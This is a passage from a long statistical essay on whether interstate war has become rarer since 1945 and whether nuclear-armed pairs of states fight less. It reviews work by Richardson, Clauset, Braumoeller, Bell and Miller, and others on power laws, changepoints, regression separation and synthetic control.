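Two of these tests need better information than the dates when countries first exploded a bomb. The Soviet Union did so in 1949, but it probably lacked a secure second strike until the 1960s, and Lieber and Press would say that its force could have become vulnerable again later. Researchers who count from 1949 can use the Berlin and Cuban crises as evidence about two nuclear states, but if they require a secure second strike on both sides, they may have to leave out the most dangerous years of the Cold War.

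## Has war between states become rarer or less deadly since 1945?

If wars still start at the same average rate as before 1945, and each is still as likely to become enormous, luck may be enough to explain the long peace. The English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson modelled war this way in the 1940s. Researchers still use his model as the benchmark, and much of the argument over the decline of war is about whether the years since 1945 depart from it.

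### Richardson's model

Richardson studied the wars of 1820 to 1945 and thought they began at random but at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. In such a process, the chance of a new war next year does not depend on how long the world has been at peace. On Clauset's list of 95 interstate wars, a new one began every 1.91 years on average. At that rate, the chance of no new war is 59% in any given year and about 7% over five years. A few five-year spells without a new war should occur in two centuries even if the average rate has not changed.

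Richardson also thought that the sizes of wars follow a power law. This means that the probability of a war with *x* deaths is proportional to *x*<sup>−α</sup>, where the constant α determines how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger. Clauset estimates α at 1.53 for the 51 of his 95 wars that had at least 7,061 battle deaths. With that value, about 30% of the wars that reach any given size also reach ten times that size. Of every 1,000 wars with at least 10,000 battle deaths, about 295 would reach 100,000, about 87 would reach a million and about 26 would reach ten million.

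Clauset illustrates this pattern with human heights, which don't follow it. If the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million people would be only 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who met a few thousand of these people, one after another, might see only tiny ones and reasonably conclude that giants did not exist. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. With an exponent as low as 1.53, the average never stabilises, however many cases one collects, because a single new extreme case can always change it substantially.

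In Clauset's fitted model, a war as deadly as the Second World War begins about once every 161 years. At that rate, the chance of going 64 years without one is about 67%, so the absence of a third world war between 1940 and 2003 would be unsurprising.

Clauset tested both parts of Richardson's model against the wars of 1823 to 2003. Of the artificial samples he generated from the fitted power law, 78% matched it less closely than the real war sizes do. The figure for the gaps between wars was 13%, a weaker fit but not weak enough to reject. One gap lasted 18 years, though at the average rate fewer than one gap in a thousand should be that long. The list may be missing a war, or the rate may not be quite constant. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, which covers conflicts between states from 1816 to 2014, finds that the gaps also follow a power law. Conflicts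 would then come in bursts with long lulls, and chance would produce quiet spells even more easily than Richardson supposed.

### How unusual was the long peace?

Of Clauset's 24 large wars, 19 began in the 117 years up to 1939 and five in the 64 years from 1940 to 2003. To test how often chance alone would produce such a lull, he kept the real starting year of each of the 95 wars and gave each war a size picked at random from the real sizes. Each repetition produced a simulated history in which the chance of a war being large never changed. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars.

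Clauset kept the real starting years in this exercise, so it can show whether wars became less likely to grow large, but not whether wars of every size became rarer. His evidence on how often wars start comes from the gaps between starting years, which showed no clear departure from a constant rate.

The violent period before the long peace was more unusual than the peace itself. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, about one every 2.7 years, and only 11% of the simulated histories had a stretch as bad. The other nine large wars before 1940 began in the 91 years from 1823 to 1913, about one every ten years. At that rate, about six would be expected in the 64 years after 1939, and there were five. The post-war decades look very peaceful compared with the three decades before them, but not much more peaceful than the nineteenth century.

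Clauset also estimated how long the post-war pattern would have to last before it counted as a real change. He simulated future wars at the historical rate and compared them with a future in which large wars kept starting at the post-war rate of one every 12.8 years. That future would have to continue for about another hundred years before fewer than 5% of the simulated histories had as few large wars. Even if no large war had started anywhere after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter.

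### Fixing the date in advance

A much simpler test gives a different impression. If the rate of large wars was constant from 1823 to 2003, each of the 24 had a 64/181 chance, or about 35%, of falling in the last 64 years. One would expect about 8.5 of them there. The probability of five or fewer comes from the binomial formula:

P(5 or fewer) = Σ<sub>k=0…5</sub> C(24, k) × (64/181)<sup>k</sup> × (117/181)<sup>24−k</sup> ≈ 0.10

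The binomial test's probability of 10% is much lower than Clauset's 62%, mainly because it measures the chance of a stretch this quiet in the last 64 years. Clauset's figure is the chance of such a stretch anywhere in a history, which is higher because the stretch could fall in many different periods.

Which test is fairer depends on why we are looking at these years. If historians chose them because they were quiet, they could have chosen a quiet period anywhere in the record, and Clauset's test allows for that. But the atomic bomb is a reason to choose 1945 that doesn't depend on counting the wars afterwards, and Brodie was already predicting its effects in 1946. A test with a fixed date is therefore more appropriate for asking whether nuclear weapons changed war. That date should be 1945, because starting in 1940, just after the deadliest war on the list had begun, makes the evidence for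 a change look stronger. With the later start, the probability rises to about 0.16 if all five large wars fell in the remaining 59 years.

Neither test is good at detecting a change, because large wars are rare. Suppose that large wars became half as common in 1940 and that a researcher knew the old rate exactly. At the old rate, the researcher would expect 10.4 large wars in the next 64 years and would need to see four or fewer to reject "no change" at the usual 5% level. With the rate halved, the chance of seeing so few would be only about 41%. Even if large wars became two-thirds less common, the test would miss the change about a quarter of the time. Clauset says that any change since the Second World War cannot have been dramatic, but by this calculation the tests could easily have missed a halving.

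If we allow different rates before and after 1940, and choose the rates that fit best, the same counts of large wars are about 3.3 times as probable as they are under a single constant rate. Someone who initially thought a change in 1940 exactly as likely as not should therefore end up at most about 77% confident that there was one. This is some evidence of a decline, but it is far from proof.

### Longer records

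A larger sample of wars gives a statistical test more power to detect a trend. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) assembled 565 conflicts with more than 3,000 deaths each, from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in AD 60 to the war against Islamic State. They found no trend in the number of large conflicts over the last 500 years, for which the records are more reliable. Taleb's later book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), estimates the average wait for a conflict with at least ten million deaths at 136 years. If such conflicts follow a Poisson process, the chance of seventy years without one is about 60%.

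Ancient death tolls are often little better than guesses. The usual figure for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China is 13 million, but the true number could be a tenth of that. Historians long relied on a tax census that recorded a huge fall in population, but the count may have fallen partly because the rebellion left fewer officials to take it. Cirillo and Taleb dealt with this uncertainty by repeatedly picking a random toll between the lowest and highest estimates for each conflict, and by removing some conflicts from the list. Their main results hardly changed.

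Cirillo and Taleb also argue that past wars understate how deadly future ones may be. A record of a heavy-tailed process will usually not contain the worst event the process could produce, so its average is too low. They used the world's population as an upper limit on deaths in a war and estimated that the true average is at least 1.5 times the average of the conflicts on their list.

Extending the record has a drawback, however, because their list includes civil wars and mass killings by governments, such as those under Stalin and Mao. Whatever prevents wars between states may not prevent these, so a weapon that ended war among the great powers could leave most of the list unaffected.

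The political scientist Bear Braumoeller counted only systemic wars, the kind that involve the leading powers, over five centuries. He found about two per century, or a 2% chance each year, according to *An End to War*, a summary from his research centre, the Mershon Center at Ohio State University. At that rate, the chance of seventy years without one is about 24%, and it takes about 150 years for the chance to fall to 5%, so he thought it was too early to call the absence of such a war a trend.

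### Looking for a break

Michael Spagat and the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that nobody should conclude that war had not changed since 1945 without directly comparing the years before and after. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) describes Spagat and Pinker's argument with Cirillo and Taleb as part of a very public dispute in a magazine for statisticians. Pinker's 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* popularised the idea that violence of all kinds has declined.

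Researchers have since made that comparison, and several found a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used the Correlates of War list of 95 interstate wars, as Clauset had. They looked for the year that best divides the list into two sets of wars with different sizes, rather than choosing a date themselves. The most likely year was 1950, after which wars seem to have been smaller.

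They could disagree with Clauset partly because they modelled the sizes of all the wars rather than concentrating on the largest. The typical war may have become smaller after 1950 while the chance of a war becoming enormous stayed the same. *Hemoclysm Working Paper* explains that Clauset and Braumoeller each fitted one power law to the wars up to the end of the Second World War and another to those since, and could not reject the hypothesis that the slopes were the same. Both took this as a sign of continuity, but with so few huge wars, the test could miss a sizeable difference.

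The date of the break is also uncertain. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the Korean War was the best guess, but that the change could have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. An earlier analysis by the Oslo statisticians had favoured 1965, hence the title of PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*. The data can't show whether any nuclear arsenal was enough, which would fit a break in 1945, or whether both superpowers needed a secure second strike, which would fit a break in the mid-1960s.

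Fagan and colleagues allowed for any number of breaks. Their program divides a list of wars, ordered by starting date, into segments and scores how well a single distribution fits each one. It also applies a penalty for every break, because adding breaks always improves the fit. They first tested various methods on artificial power-law data in which they had planted the breaks. Many standard methods found breaks that weren't there. Of the two penalties they preferred, one was usually more accurate but produced many false breaks when the data had no real ones, and the other was more reliable in that case. They put most trust in breaks that appeared with both penalties.

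Both versions of the method found a break in the Correlates of War data just before the First World War and another just after the Second. When the researchers divided deaths by world population, possible breaks also appeared in 1883 and 1994, but the two versions' results agreed less closely. In Kristian Gleditsch's list of wars, the population-adjusted figures showed a clear break in 1994 and less certain ones around 1840 and in the mid-1930s. Reassuringly, the method found no break in a list of wars between groups that are not states. Overall, the researchers concluded that the sizes of wars had changed around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994.

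The University of York announced this work under the headline *Study settles the score on whether the modern world is less violent* (2020), which is too strong. The lists include civil and colonial wars, so a break in them need not be a break in wars between states. The method also uses only the order of the wars, not the time between them, so it can't detect a fall in how often they start. The two best-supported breaks come on either side of the world wars, which mainly suggests that 1910 to 1950 was an exceptionally deadly period. Nuclear weapons might help explain the end of that period but can't explain its start, and they have no obvious connection with a change in the 1830s or 1994. If war sizes changed at least twice for other reasons, they could have done so in 1950 as well.

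### Dividing by people

The size of any decline since 1945 depends heavily on whether one adjusts for population growth. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, examined 570 wars from 1816 to 2007, including civil wars, and tested every year from 1859 to 1970 as a possible turning point. For each year, he estimated the probability that the share of wars above various sizes had fallen. With raw death counts, the average probability never rose above 0.37. With deaths divided by world population, it passed 0.66, a level he treats as "likely", around the Second World War and peaked in 1947.

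The figure of 0.37 is a little too low, because one of the sizes he averaged over was 1,000 deaths. Every war on the list is at least that large, so the share above it can't fall. Correcting for this would still leave the probability below a half. Spagat and van Weezel had found the same sensitivity. When they repeated Clauset's comparison with deaths per 100,000 people, the evidence shifted towards a decline, according to the abstract in HumanProgress' *A new entry in the decline of war debate*.

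Adjusting for population greatly raises the death tolls of old wars in Cirillo and Taleb's data. The last column gives each war's death toll as the same share of the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion.

| Conflict | Estimated deaths | Share of world population | Equivalent in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Kingdoms wars, China, 3rd century | 38 million | 18.8% | 1.35 billion |
| An Lushan rebellion, China, 755–763 | 13 million | 5.4% | 389 million |
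| First World War | 15 million | 0.9% | 63 million |
| Second World War | 73 million | 3.2% | 228 million |

Relative to population, the An Lushan rebellion was deadlier than the Second World War, although the usual estimate of its deaths is less than a fifth as high. If the rebellion killed only 1.3 million people, it would rank well below the First World War. Dividing by population gives more weight to deaths in the oldest wars, and therefore also to errors in the estimates of those deaths.

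Van Weezel's result suggests that a person's risk of dying in a war has probably fallen. When war deaths are adjusted for population, the share of wars since 1947 that exceeded a given size was, for most sizes, about half what the earlier record would have predicted. This could have happened without governments becoming more cautious. If wars killed as many people as before while the population grew from about 2.3 billion in the 1940s to 7.2 billion in 2015, the risk per person would fall by about two-thirds.

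Improvements in military medicine make all the death counts harder to interpret. Van Weezel mentions Tanisha Fazal's argument that better care has kept many wounded soldiers alive who would once have died. If so, two wars with equally heavy fighting could have very different numbers of battle deaths, and some of the apparent decline in the size of wars would be due to better medical care and evacuation.

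### Dividing by pairs of states

Braumoeller thought war deaths were a poor guide to how warlike governments are, because a government starting a war can't predict how long or bloody it will be. He instead counted uses of force, such as missile strikes and border skirmishes, since any of these might lead to war. The yearly number stayed fairly level until the First World War and then rose steadily.

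The number of countries also rose, so Braumoeller divided the number of uses of force by the number of pairs of countries that could have fought. But most pairs, such as Bolivia and Botswana, which are small and on different continents, have no occasion to fight. When he counted only the pairs that mattered to each other politically, which depends largely on geography and military power, he found essentially no change in the use of force over 200 years.

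Braumoeller concluded that countries had become less able to fight, but no less willing. He explained in the Mershon Center's *Is War Really Disappearing?* (2013) that the break-up of empires left countries that were smaller, weaker and farther apart. This is a reasonable objection to the view that war declined because human nature improved. It is less useful for judging how much war to expect, since a government that can't reach its enemy won't fight it, even if it wants to.

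Braumoeller developed the argument in his book *Only the Dead* (2019). Its central claim, according to Reiter's review, *Only the Dead and the Future of War* (2020), is that interstate war has become neither more nor less frequent worldwide since 1816, despite local exceptions such as Western Europe after 1945. The publisher's description, reprinted by the bookseller jpc, adds that the rate at which states started conflicts rose for nearly two centuries and dropped after the Cold War. But according to the page for his research project, *Trends in International Warfare*, Braumoeller concluded that extremely lethal wars are no less likely today than in the 1930s.

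Nuclear weapons alone do not easily explain a drop after the Cold War, because it came more than forty years after the first bombs, when the most dangerous nuclear rivalry was ending. Fagan and colleagues find a break at about the same time, in 1994, but their data include civil wars, many of which ended when the superpowers stopped funding them.

Reiter agrees that interstate war did not become less frequent worldwide during the Cold War, partly because the standard list leaves out some wars. He and two colleagues made a new list with a threshold of 500 battle deaths. It includes fighting between China and Taiwan in the 1950s, between France and Tunisia in 1961, between Indonesia and Malaysia in the 1960s, and further fighting between China and Vietnam in the 1980s. Leaving these out makes the period after 1945 look too peaceful. The standard list also has gaps in the nineteenth century,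 which make the later period look too violent by comparison. Nobody knows which omission is larger.

A worldwide total can also hide changes that cancel out. Clauset suggests that war may have become rarer among the European powers while becoming more common in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia. The nine states with nuclear weapons form only 36 pairs, out of more than 18,000 among the members of the United Nations. Nuclear weapons could have ended major war between the states in those 36 pairs without clearly changing the number of wars worldwide. The global trend, whether flat or falling, is therefore weak evidence for or against the nuclear revolution.

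### The record since 2003

Most of these studies use data that stop in 2003 or 2007, and war between states nearly disappeared for a while after that. When Reiter wrote his review in July 2020, he found no interstate war since 2003, with the arguable exception of the fighting between Russia and Ukraine. He called this the longest such peace since before Napoleon, although Clauset's list has an 18-year gap between the starts of two wars. At Clauset's average rate, a given gap has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of lasting 17 years or more. For a few years, this lull was better evidence that wars had become rarer than anything in the data up to 2003.

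Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Uppsala programme's count of interstate conflicts rose from two in 2023 to four in 2024, the highest since 1987, and to a record eight in 2025. DW's *'Conflict Trends': Civil wars, international fights hit high* (2026) lists conflicts between Russia and Ukraine, India and Pakistan, Afghanistan and Pakistan, and Cambodia and Thailand. Uppsala University adds those between Iran and Israel, and Israel and Syria. Rustad notes that several of the eight were border disputes that had long been dormant.

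These eight conflicts are not directly comparable to the wars in Clauset's series. Uppsala includes conflicts with at least 25 deaths in a year, while Clauset's threshold for a large war is more than a thousand times higher. Uppsala's death counts include civilians killed in the fighting, according to Our World in Data, while Clauset's data exclude them. Uppsala also counts a conflict in every year it is active, so a ten-year war appears ten times, while Clauset counts it once, in the year it began. The increase to eight therefore shows that more states are fighting one another, but not that large wars have become more common.

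Pakistan and Israel each took part in two of the six conflicts named above, so the six are not independent. Whether 2025 was a record also depends on whether the count is adjusted for the number of states. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now. Per possible pair of members, eight conflicts today are equivalent to about half a conflict then. By that measure 2025 was not a record, but most of the added pairs are countries unlikely to fight each other, such as Bolivia and Botswana, so the plain count is probably the better measure.

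Uppsala recorded at least 94,700 deaths in the war between Russia and Ukraine in 2025 alone, about 62% of all battle-related deaths in the world that year. The war is almost certainly large by Clauset's definition. If it is the only such war to have begun since 2003, six have begun in the 86 years from 1940 to 2025, or about one every 14 years. That is even lower than the post-war rate he assumed when he projected the long peace forward.

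This changes the result of the simple test, which gave a probability of 0.10 for the data up to 2003. With 25 large wars in 203 years, the chance that six or fewer would fall in the last 86 is about 0.046, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. If the count starts in 1945 and all six wars began after that, the chance is about 0.075. One more large war since 1940 would raise the 0.046 to about 0.08. The evidence that large wars have become rarer is therefore stronger than it was in 2003, even with the war in Ukraine, but a single new war could weaken it again.

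Five of the six conflicts named above involved a state with nuclear weapons. Only the conflict between India and Pakistan had a nuclear-armed state on each side.

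## Are nuclear-armed states less likely to fight each other?

A worldwide count of wars can hide what happens among the few nuclear states, so researchers have compared pairs of states that both have nuclear weapons with pairs in which one or neither does. The standard list of wars includes only one between nuclear-armed states, the Kargil War of 1999. It is hard to estimate how many wars these states would have fought with each other without the weapons.

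### Comparing pairs of states

Most of this research uses dyad-years. France and Germany in 1955 are one observation, and France and Germany in 1956 are another. *Dyadic Models of Conflict*, an online guide to the method, describes it as the dominant approach in quantitative research on why countries go to war. For every dyad-year, researchers record whether the two states fought and whether both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. They then usually fit a logistic regression:

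ln(odds of war) = α + β × (1 if both states are nuclear, otherwise 0) + controls

The odds of war are the chance of war divided by the chance of no war, and β measures how those odds differ for nuclear pairs. If β is −0.69, a nuclear pair has about half the odds of war of a pair that matches it on every other variable in the model, because e<sup>−0.69</sup> is about 0.5.

The controls allow comparison between pairs of states that are otherwise similar. They usually include the distance between the two capitals, the balance of military power, trade, alliances, how democratic the less democratic state is, and how long the pair has been at peace. Without them, the peace between Britain and France would count as evidence that nuclear weapons prevent war, even though the two countries have many other reasons not to fight.

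Statistical controls can't fully solve the problem, because states do not acquire nuclear weapons at random. Some build them because they already have a dangerous enemy, as Pakistan did, and their later conflicts may make the weapons look more dangerous than they are. Other nuclear states are far apart and have armed forces strong enough to make even a conventional war very destructive, which makes the weapons look more effective at preventing war than they are.

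One solution would be to find an instrument, a factor that affects whether states acquire nuclear weapons but has no other effect on whether they fight. In their unpublished draft *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Kroenig and Trager (2015) looked for one and found nothing suitable.

Dyad-years also overstate how much evidence there is. Two countries at peace this year will probably be at peace next year, so fifty years of peace between Britain and France are not fifty separate tests of deterrence. *Dangerous Dyads Revisited* (Buhaug 2005) notes that studies now have to account for this dependence over time to get published. Pairs of states also depend on each other, since a war like Korea involves many pairs at once.

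### The factor of 2.7 million

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) compared pairs of nuclear-armed states with all other pairs, and examined low-level disputes separately from wars. It found that both disputes and wars were more likely when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. When both had them, the odds of war dropped steeply, but the states took more risks in minor disputes. These results appeared to strongly support both the nuclear peace hypothesis and the stability-instability paradox.

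Rauchhaus's estimate of the effect of nuclear weapons on war implied that pairs of nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight, according to Bell and Miller's *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). Bell and Miller reproduced his results from the data and code that the journal had required him to deposit, and found that a computational error had inflated the effect by a factor of several million.

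The raw numbers, which Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, took from Rauchhaus's data, show how little there was to work with.

| Dyad-years | With a war | Without a war |
|---|---|---|
| Both states nuclear | 0 | 805 |
| All other pairs | 62 | 454,752 |

The other pairs fought about once every 7,300 dyad-years. If nuclear pairs fought 2.7 million times less often, the 36 nuclear pairs that exist today would have one war about every 550 million years. India and Pakistan fought the Kargil War in 1999. The table doesn't include it, but the usual acquisition dates give about 805 dyad-years only if the data run to 2000, so 1999 is probably coded as a year of peace.

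### Why zero wars break the regression

Logistic regression estimates β as the value that makes the observed data most probable. With no wars among nuclear pairs, a β of −10 fits better than −5, and −20 fits better still. There is no best value, because the fit keeps improving as β approaches minus infinity. The software stops when the improvement becomes too small to matter, so the estimate it reports is close to arbitrary. Statisticians call this problem separation. A factor of 2.7 million corresponds to a β of about −14.8, which is the sort of estimate separation produces.

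Separation also makes the usual significance test, the Wald test, unreliable. The test divides the estimate by its standard error, which grows faster than the estimate as β approaches minus infinity. Rainey (2023), in *Hypothesis Tests under Separation*, gives an example in which a treatment perfectly predicts 500 successes and 500 failures. The probability of this happening by chance is about 2 in 10<sup>301</sup>, but standard software reports a Wald p-value of 0.998, as if there were no evidence of an effect.

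A popular remedy, Firth's method, keeps the estimate finite. In a simple table like the one above, it amounts to adding half a case to each cell. Beiser-McGrath shows that this can reverse the result. Half a war in 806 dyad-years is a rate of about 0.062%, compared with 0.014% for the other pairs, so nuclear pairs seem to fight about four and a half times as often as other pairs, even though they never fought in the data. (Beiser-McGrath gives a factor of six, from rounded rates.) He recommends a different default, which never changes the estimate's sign. According to *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* (2017), the assumption behind Firth's method also often produces confidence intervals that are too narrow.

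Bell and Miller concluded that nuclear pairs are not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. Rainey lists them among the researchers who used penalized estimates, the family that includes Firth's method, so their result might partly reflect the penalty. But the raw counts lead to the same conclusion without a penalty. Nuclear pairs fought no wars in 805 dyad-years. At the other pairs' rate, the expected number is about 0.11, and the chance of seeing none is about 90%. The likelihood-ratio test, which Rainey shows still works under separation, gives a p-value of about 0.64.

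But that isn't evidence that nuclear weapons have no effect, because the average pair of states is a poor guide to what the United States and the Soviet Union would have done without the bomb.

### What zero wars can rule out

When no war has happened, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the risk. If each of *N* dyad-years carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance of no wars is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. This chance is 5% when *p* is close to 3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true risk were higher than 3/*N*, the chance of seeing no wars would be less than 5%.

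The number of dyad-years depends on the acquisition dates. The first Soviet test created one nuclear pair, which has existed for 77 years if we count both 1949 and 2025. Britain then added two pairs, France three, and so on. If India and Pakistan both count from 1998, the total through 2025 is 1,490 dyad-years. If India counts from 1974 and Pakistan from 1990, it is 1,690. Including South Africa would add fewer than a hundred.

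If Kargil doesn't count as a war, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.2% per pair per year with either set of dates. That is still around 13 to 15 times the rate for the other pairs in Rauchhaus's data. Today's 36 pairs would have to avoid war for nearly six more centuries to bring the limit down to that rate.

Counting Kargil raises the upper limit to about 0.3%, because the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 when there has been one event. The best estimate changes much more, rising from zero wars to one in 1,490 or 1,690 dyad-years. Nuclear pairs would then have fought four or five times as often as the other pairs, so the comparison depends on whether we count a single war that killed around a thousand soldiers.

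A better comparison is with rivals that did not both have nuclear weapons. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) examines six nuclear rivalries, three of them only in graphs. Each pair can be compared before and after both states had nuclear weapons. The table counts wars on the Correlates of War list, starting in 1946 or in the year the younger state was founded. It treats India as nuclear-armed from 1974 and Pakistan from 1990.

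| Pair | Years before both had the bomb | Wars | Years since, through 2025 | Wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union/Russia | 3 | 0 | 77 | 0 |
| United States and China | 15 | 1 | 62 | 0 |
| Soviet Union/Russia and China | 15 | 0 | 62 | 0 |
| China and India | 25 | 1 | 52 | 0 |
| India and Pakistan | 43 | 3 | 36 | 1 |
| United States and North Korea | 58 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 159 | 6 | 309 | 1 |

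Pairs of nuclear-armed states look much more peaceful than the same pairs did before both had nuclear weapons. They went to war in about 3.8% of years before then and in 0.3% of years since. Even with the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan included, the upper limit on the later rate is only about 1.5%.

The Korean War appears twice in the table, so there were five separate wars in the earlier years and one in the later years. If the rate had never changed, each of the six would have had a 34% chance of falling in the earlier years, and the probability of five or more doing so would be about 2%. If India and Pakistan both count from 1998, that probability rises to about 4.5%. This is reasonable evidence that war between these rivals became less frequent.

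This comparison probably overstates the change. People think of these pairs as rivals partly because they fought, and pairs chosen that way will tend to look calmer later. The evidence also depends heavily on India and Pakistan. Without them, only the Korean War and the Sino-Indian war of 1962 remain, and the probability that both would fall in the earlier years by chance is about 9%. India and Pakistan went from three wars in 43 years to one in 36, which could easily be chance.

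### Does the bomb embolden its owner?

Researchers have disagreed about whether small disputes are more common between nuclear states, even though such disputes are much more common than wars and so should provide firmer evidence. Rauchhaus found that they are. Bell and Miller found that the difference disappeared once they accounted for how often each pair had clashed before both had nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan, for example, were fighting over Kashmir long before either had a bomb.

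Bell and Miller did find more low-level conflict, though not more war, when only one of the two states was nuclear. They suggested that states that acquire nuclear weapons expand their interests abroad, and so get into disputes with countries they had not fought before. They thought this fitted the evidence better than the idea that nuclear weapons allow a state to provoke stronger states that would previously have deterred it.

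Suh (2023) reanalysed this result in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* and found it fragile. He objected that Bell and Miller had included every pair of states, even those with no conceivable reason to fight, and had pooled them all in a single model, as if the same baseline applied to every pair.

Pooling is risky here because nuclear states differ from other states in many ways. When the United States became a nuclear power in 1945, it also had the world's largest economy and troops in Europe and Asia. It would have had more disputes than Costa Rica even without the bomb. Pooling can make the effects of these differences look like effects of the bomb. This error is less likely when comparing the same pair of states before and after acquisition.

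Using methods that allowed for these differences, Suh found that the emboldening effect was not robust. He did find a robust deterrent effect, with other states less likely to target nuclear-armed states in military disputes. This is stronger evidence for deterrence than the absence of war between nuclear states, because disputes are common enough for a usable sample. But the finding covers disputes with any opponent, so it does not directly show that two nuclear-armed rivals are less likely to go to war.

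### Building an artificial comparison

Bailo and Goldsmith think that comparing nuclear pairs with all other pairs is a mistake. Their data cover 14,566 pairs from 1954 to 2010, and 99.5% of the dyad-years (one pair observed for one year) contain no dispute. In a pooled study, Botswana and Costa Rica count as much as India and Pakistan. The nuclear pairs also vary widely. Their data include 44 of them, counting South Africa's, and 25 had no conflict. By their measure, India and Pakistan account for about a quarter of the conflict between nuclear states but make up only 2% of the nuclear dyad-years.

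They used a method called synthetic control to build a substitute for each pair of countries they studied. They started with other pairs that had a similar history of conflict but did not both have nuclear weapons. A computer then found the weighted mixture of these pairs that best matched the real pair before both of its members had nuclear weapons, using 21 characteristics such as distance, trade and military power. Any later gap between the real pair and the mixture is the estimated effect of nuclear weapons.

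The substitute for India and Pakistan is 57% Egypt and Israel, 32% Greece and Turkey, and 11% Nicaragua and Costa Rica, with a trace of Chile and Argentina. It follows India and Pakistan's actual record fairly well until 1990, the date the researchers use for Pakistan's bomb. After that, conflict rises sharply between India and Pakistan but hardly changes in the substitute, which fits the stability-instability paradox.

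China and India do not fit it. After 1988, the year from which the study counts India as a nuclear state, conflict between them stayed close to the substitute's low level. Conflict between the United States and North Korea after 2006 was lower than the substitute's, but the data cover only four of those years.

Bailo and Goldsmith hoped that a 2015 model by Robert Powell would explain such differences. It predicts that nuclear weapons embolden a weaker state that cares more about the dispute than its stronger opponent does. Pakistan and North Korea both meet that description, but only Pakistan behaved as predicted. The researchers conclude that support for the paradox is limited, and note that the India–Pakistan rivalry became the standard example because it seemed to fit.

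Even the India–Pakistan result is open to doubt. More than half of the substitute comes from Egypt and Israel, which signed a peace treaty in 1979, so it is not surprising that the substitute stayed calm after 1990. The insurgency in Kashmir also began in the late 1980s, and the method can't separate its effects from those of Pakistan's bomb.

The measure of conflict is also a problem. It is a five-year average that combines the level of hostility with the number of deaths, but it treats all wars with at least 1,000 deaths as equally deadly. The wars of 1965 and 1971 killed more soldiers than the 1999 Kargil war, yet the average is higher around 1999 because clashes were more frequent in the preceding years. The study therefore shows that India and Pakistan clashed more often after 1990, not that their wars became larger.

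### Does a secure arsenal make small conflicts more likely?

The studies so far have mostly looked at whether a state has nuclear weapons. Kroenig and Trager instead compared pairs of nuclear-armed states with one another, because the stability-instability paradox is about whether each side could retaliate. In their model, two states may fight a conventional war and then decide whether to launch a nuclear attack. If one could destroy most of the other's arsenal by striking first, it would be tempted to do so as soon as fighting began. The weaker side would expect this and want to launch before it lost its weapons. Both states expect that a conventional war would turn nuclear, so neither starts one.

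Secure arsenals remove that danger, which produces the paradox in the model. First-strike advantages can thus discourage conventional war in Kroenig and Trager's model, whereas in Fearon's they narrow the range of acceptable settlements. Kroenig and Trager acknowledge that other models give different results. For example, an advantage in nuclear weapons might make its owner more aggressive and so raise the risk of both conventional and nuclear war.

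They tested their version on 624 dyad-years between 1950 and 1992. They called a pair stable if each state could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland.

| Nuclear balance | Dyad-years | With a militarized dispute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 306 | 32 | 10% |
| Unstable | 318 | 14 | 4% |

With controls for distance, military power, democracy and trade, the estimated increase was far larger. Moving from an unstable to a stable balance raised the predicted chance of a dispute by 952%, from 0.05% to 0.5% per year. But both predictions are small and very uncertain. The confidence interval runs from practically zero to 0.4% for the unstable pairs and from practically zero to 3.4% for the stable pairs. The raw difference, a factor of about two and a half, is a more sensible guide to the size of the effect.

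Their main definition of stability also requires much less than a secure second strike. A state with a few bombers that could reach the enemy would qualify, even if a surprise attack would destroy them on the ground. They tried two stricter measures, based on the size and variety of the arsenals, and again found more disputes when the balance was stable.

Rivals that expect trouble may work harder to build weapons that can reach each other, which would produce the same pattern even if stability had no effect. Kroenig and Trager checked for this by leaving out the US-Soviet and India-Pakistan pairs. Stable pairs still had more disputes, so those two rivalries are less likely to explain the result, but the same problem could affect the remaining pairs. The Soviet Union and China, for example, count as an unstable pair during their 1969 border clash because, by the study's dates, China could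 not reach the Soviet homeland until 1975.

The pattern matches the paradox, but the outcome includes threats and displays of force as well as fighting. These data contain no conventional wars between nuclear states, so they don't show that secure arsenals cause such wars.

*Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026) argues that research on this question has produced mixed results because it overlooks indirect conflicts, which the paper describes as a distinct and prominent form of limited conflict. If two nuclear states don't fight each other directly but support opposite sides in a third country, a dataset of conflicts between pairs of states may record them as at peace. Nuclear weapons could then appear to have prevented a conflict that they had only moved elsewhere.

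### What the comparisons can establish about cause

These studies undermine the strongest claim, that nuclear weapons make war between their owners practically impossible. The figure of 2.7 million came from a faulty calculation, and there are too few years of data on pairs of nuclear-armed states to demonstrate an effect close to that size. The studies also give little support to the fear that nuclear weapons generally make their owners start more conflicts.

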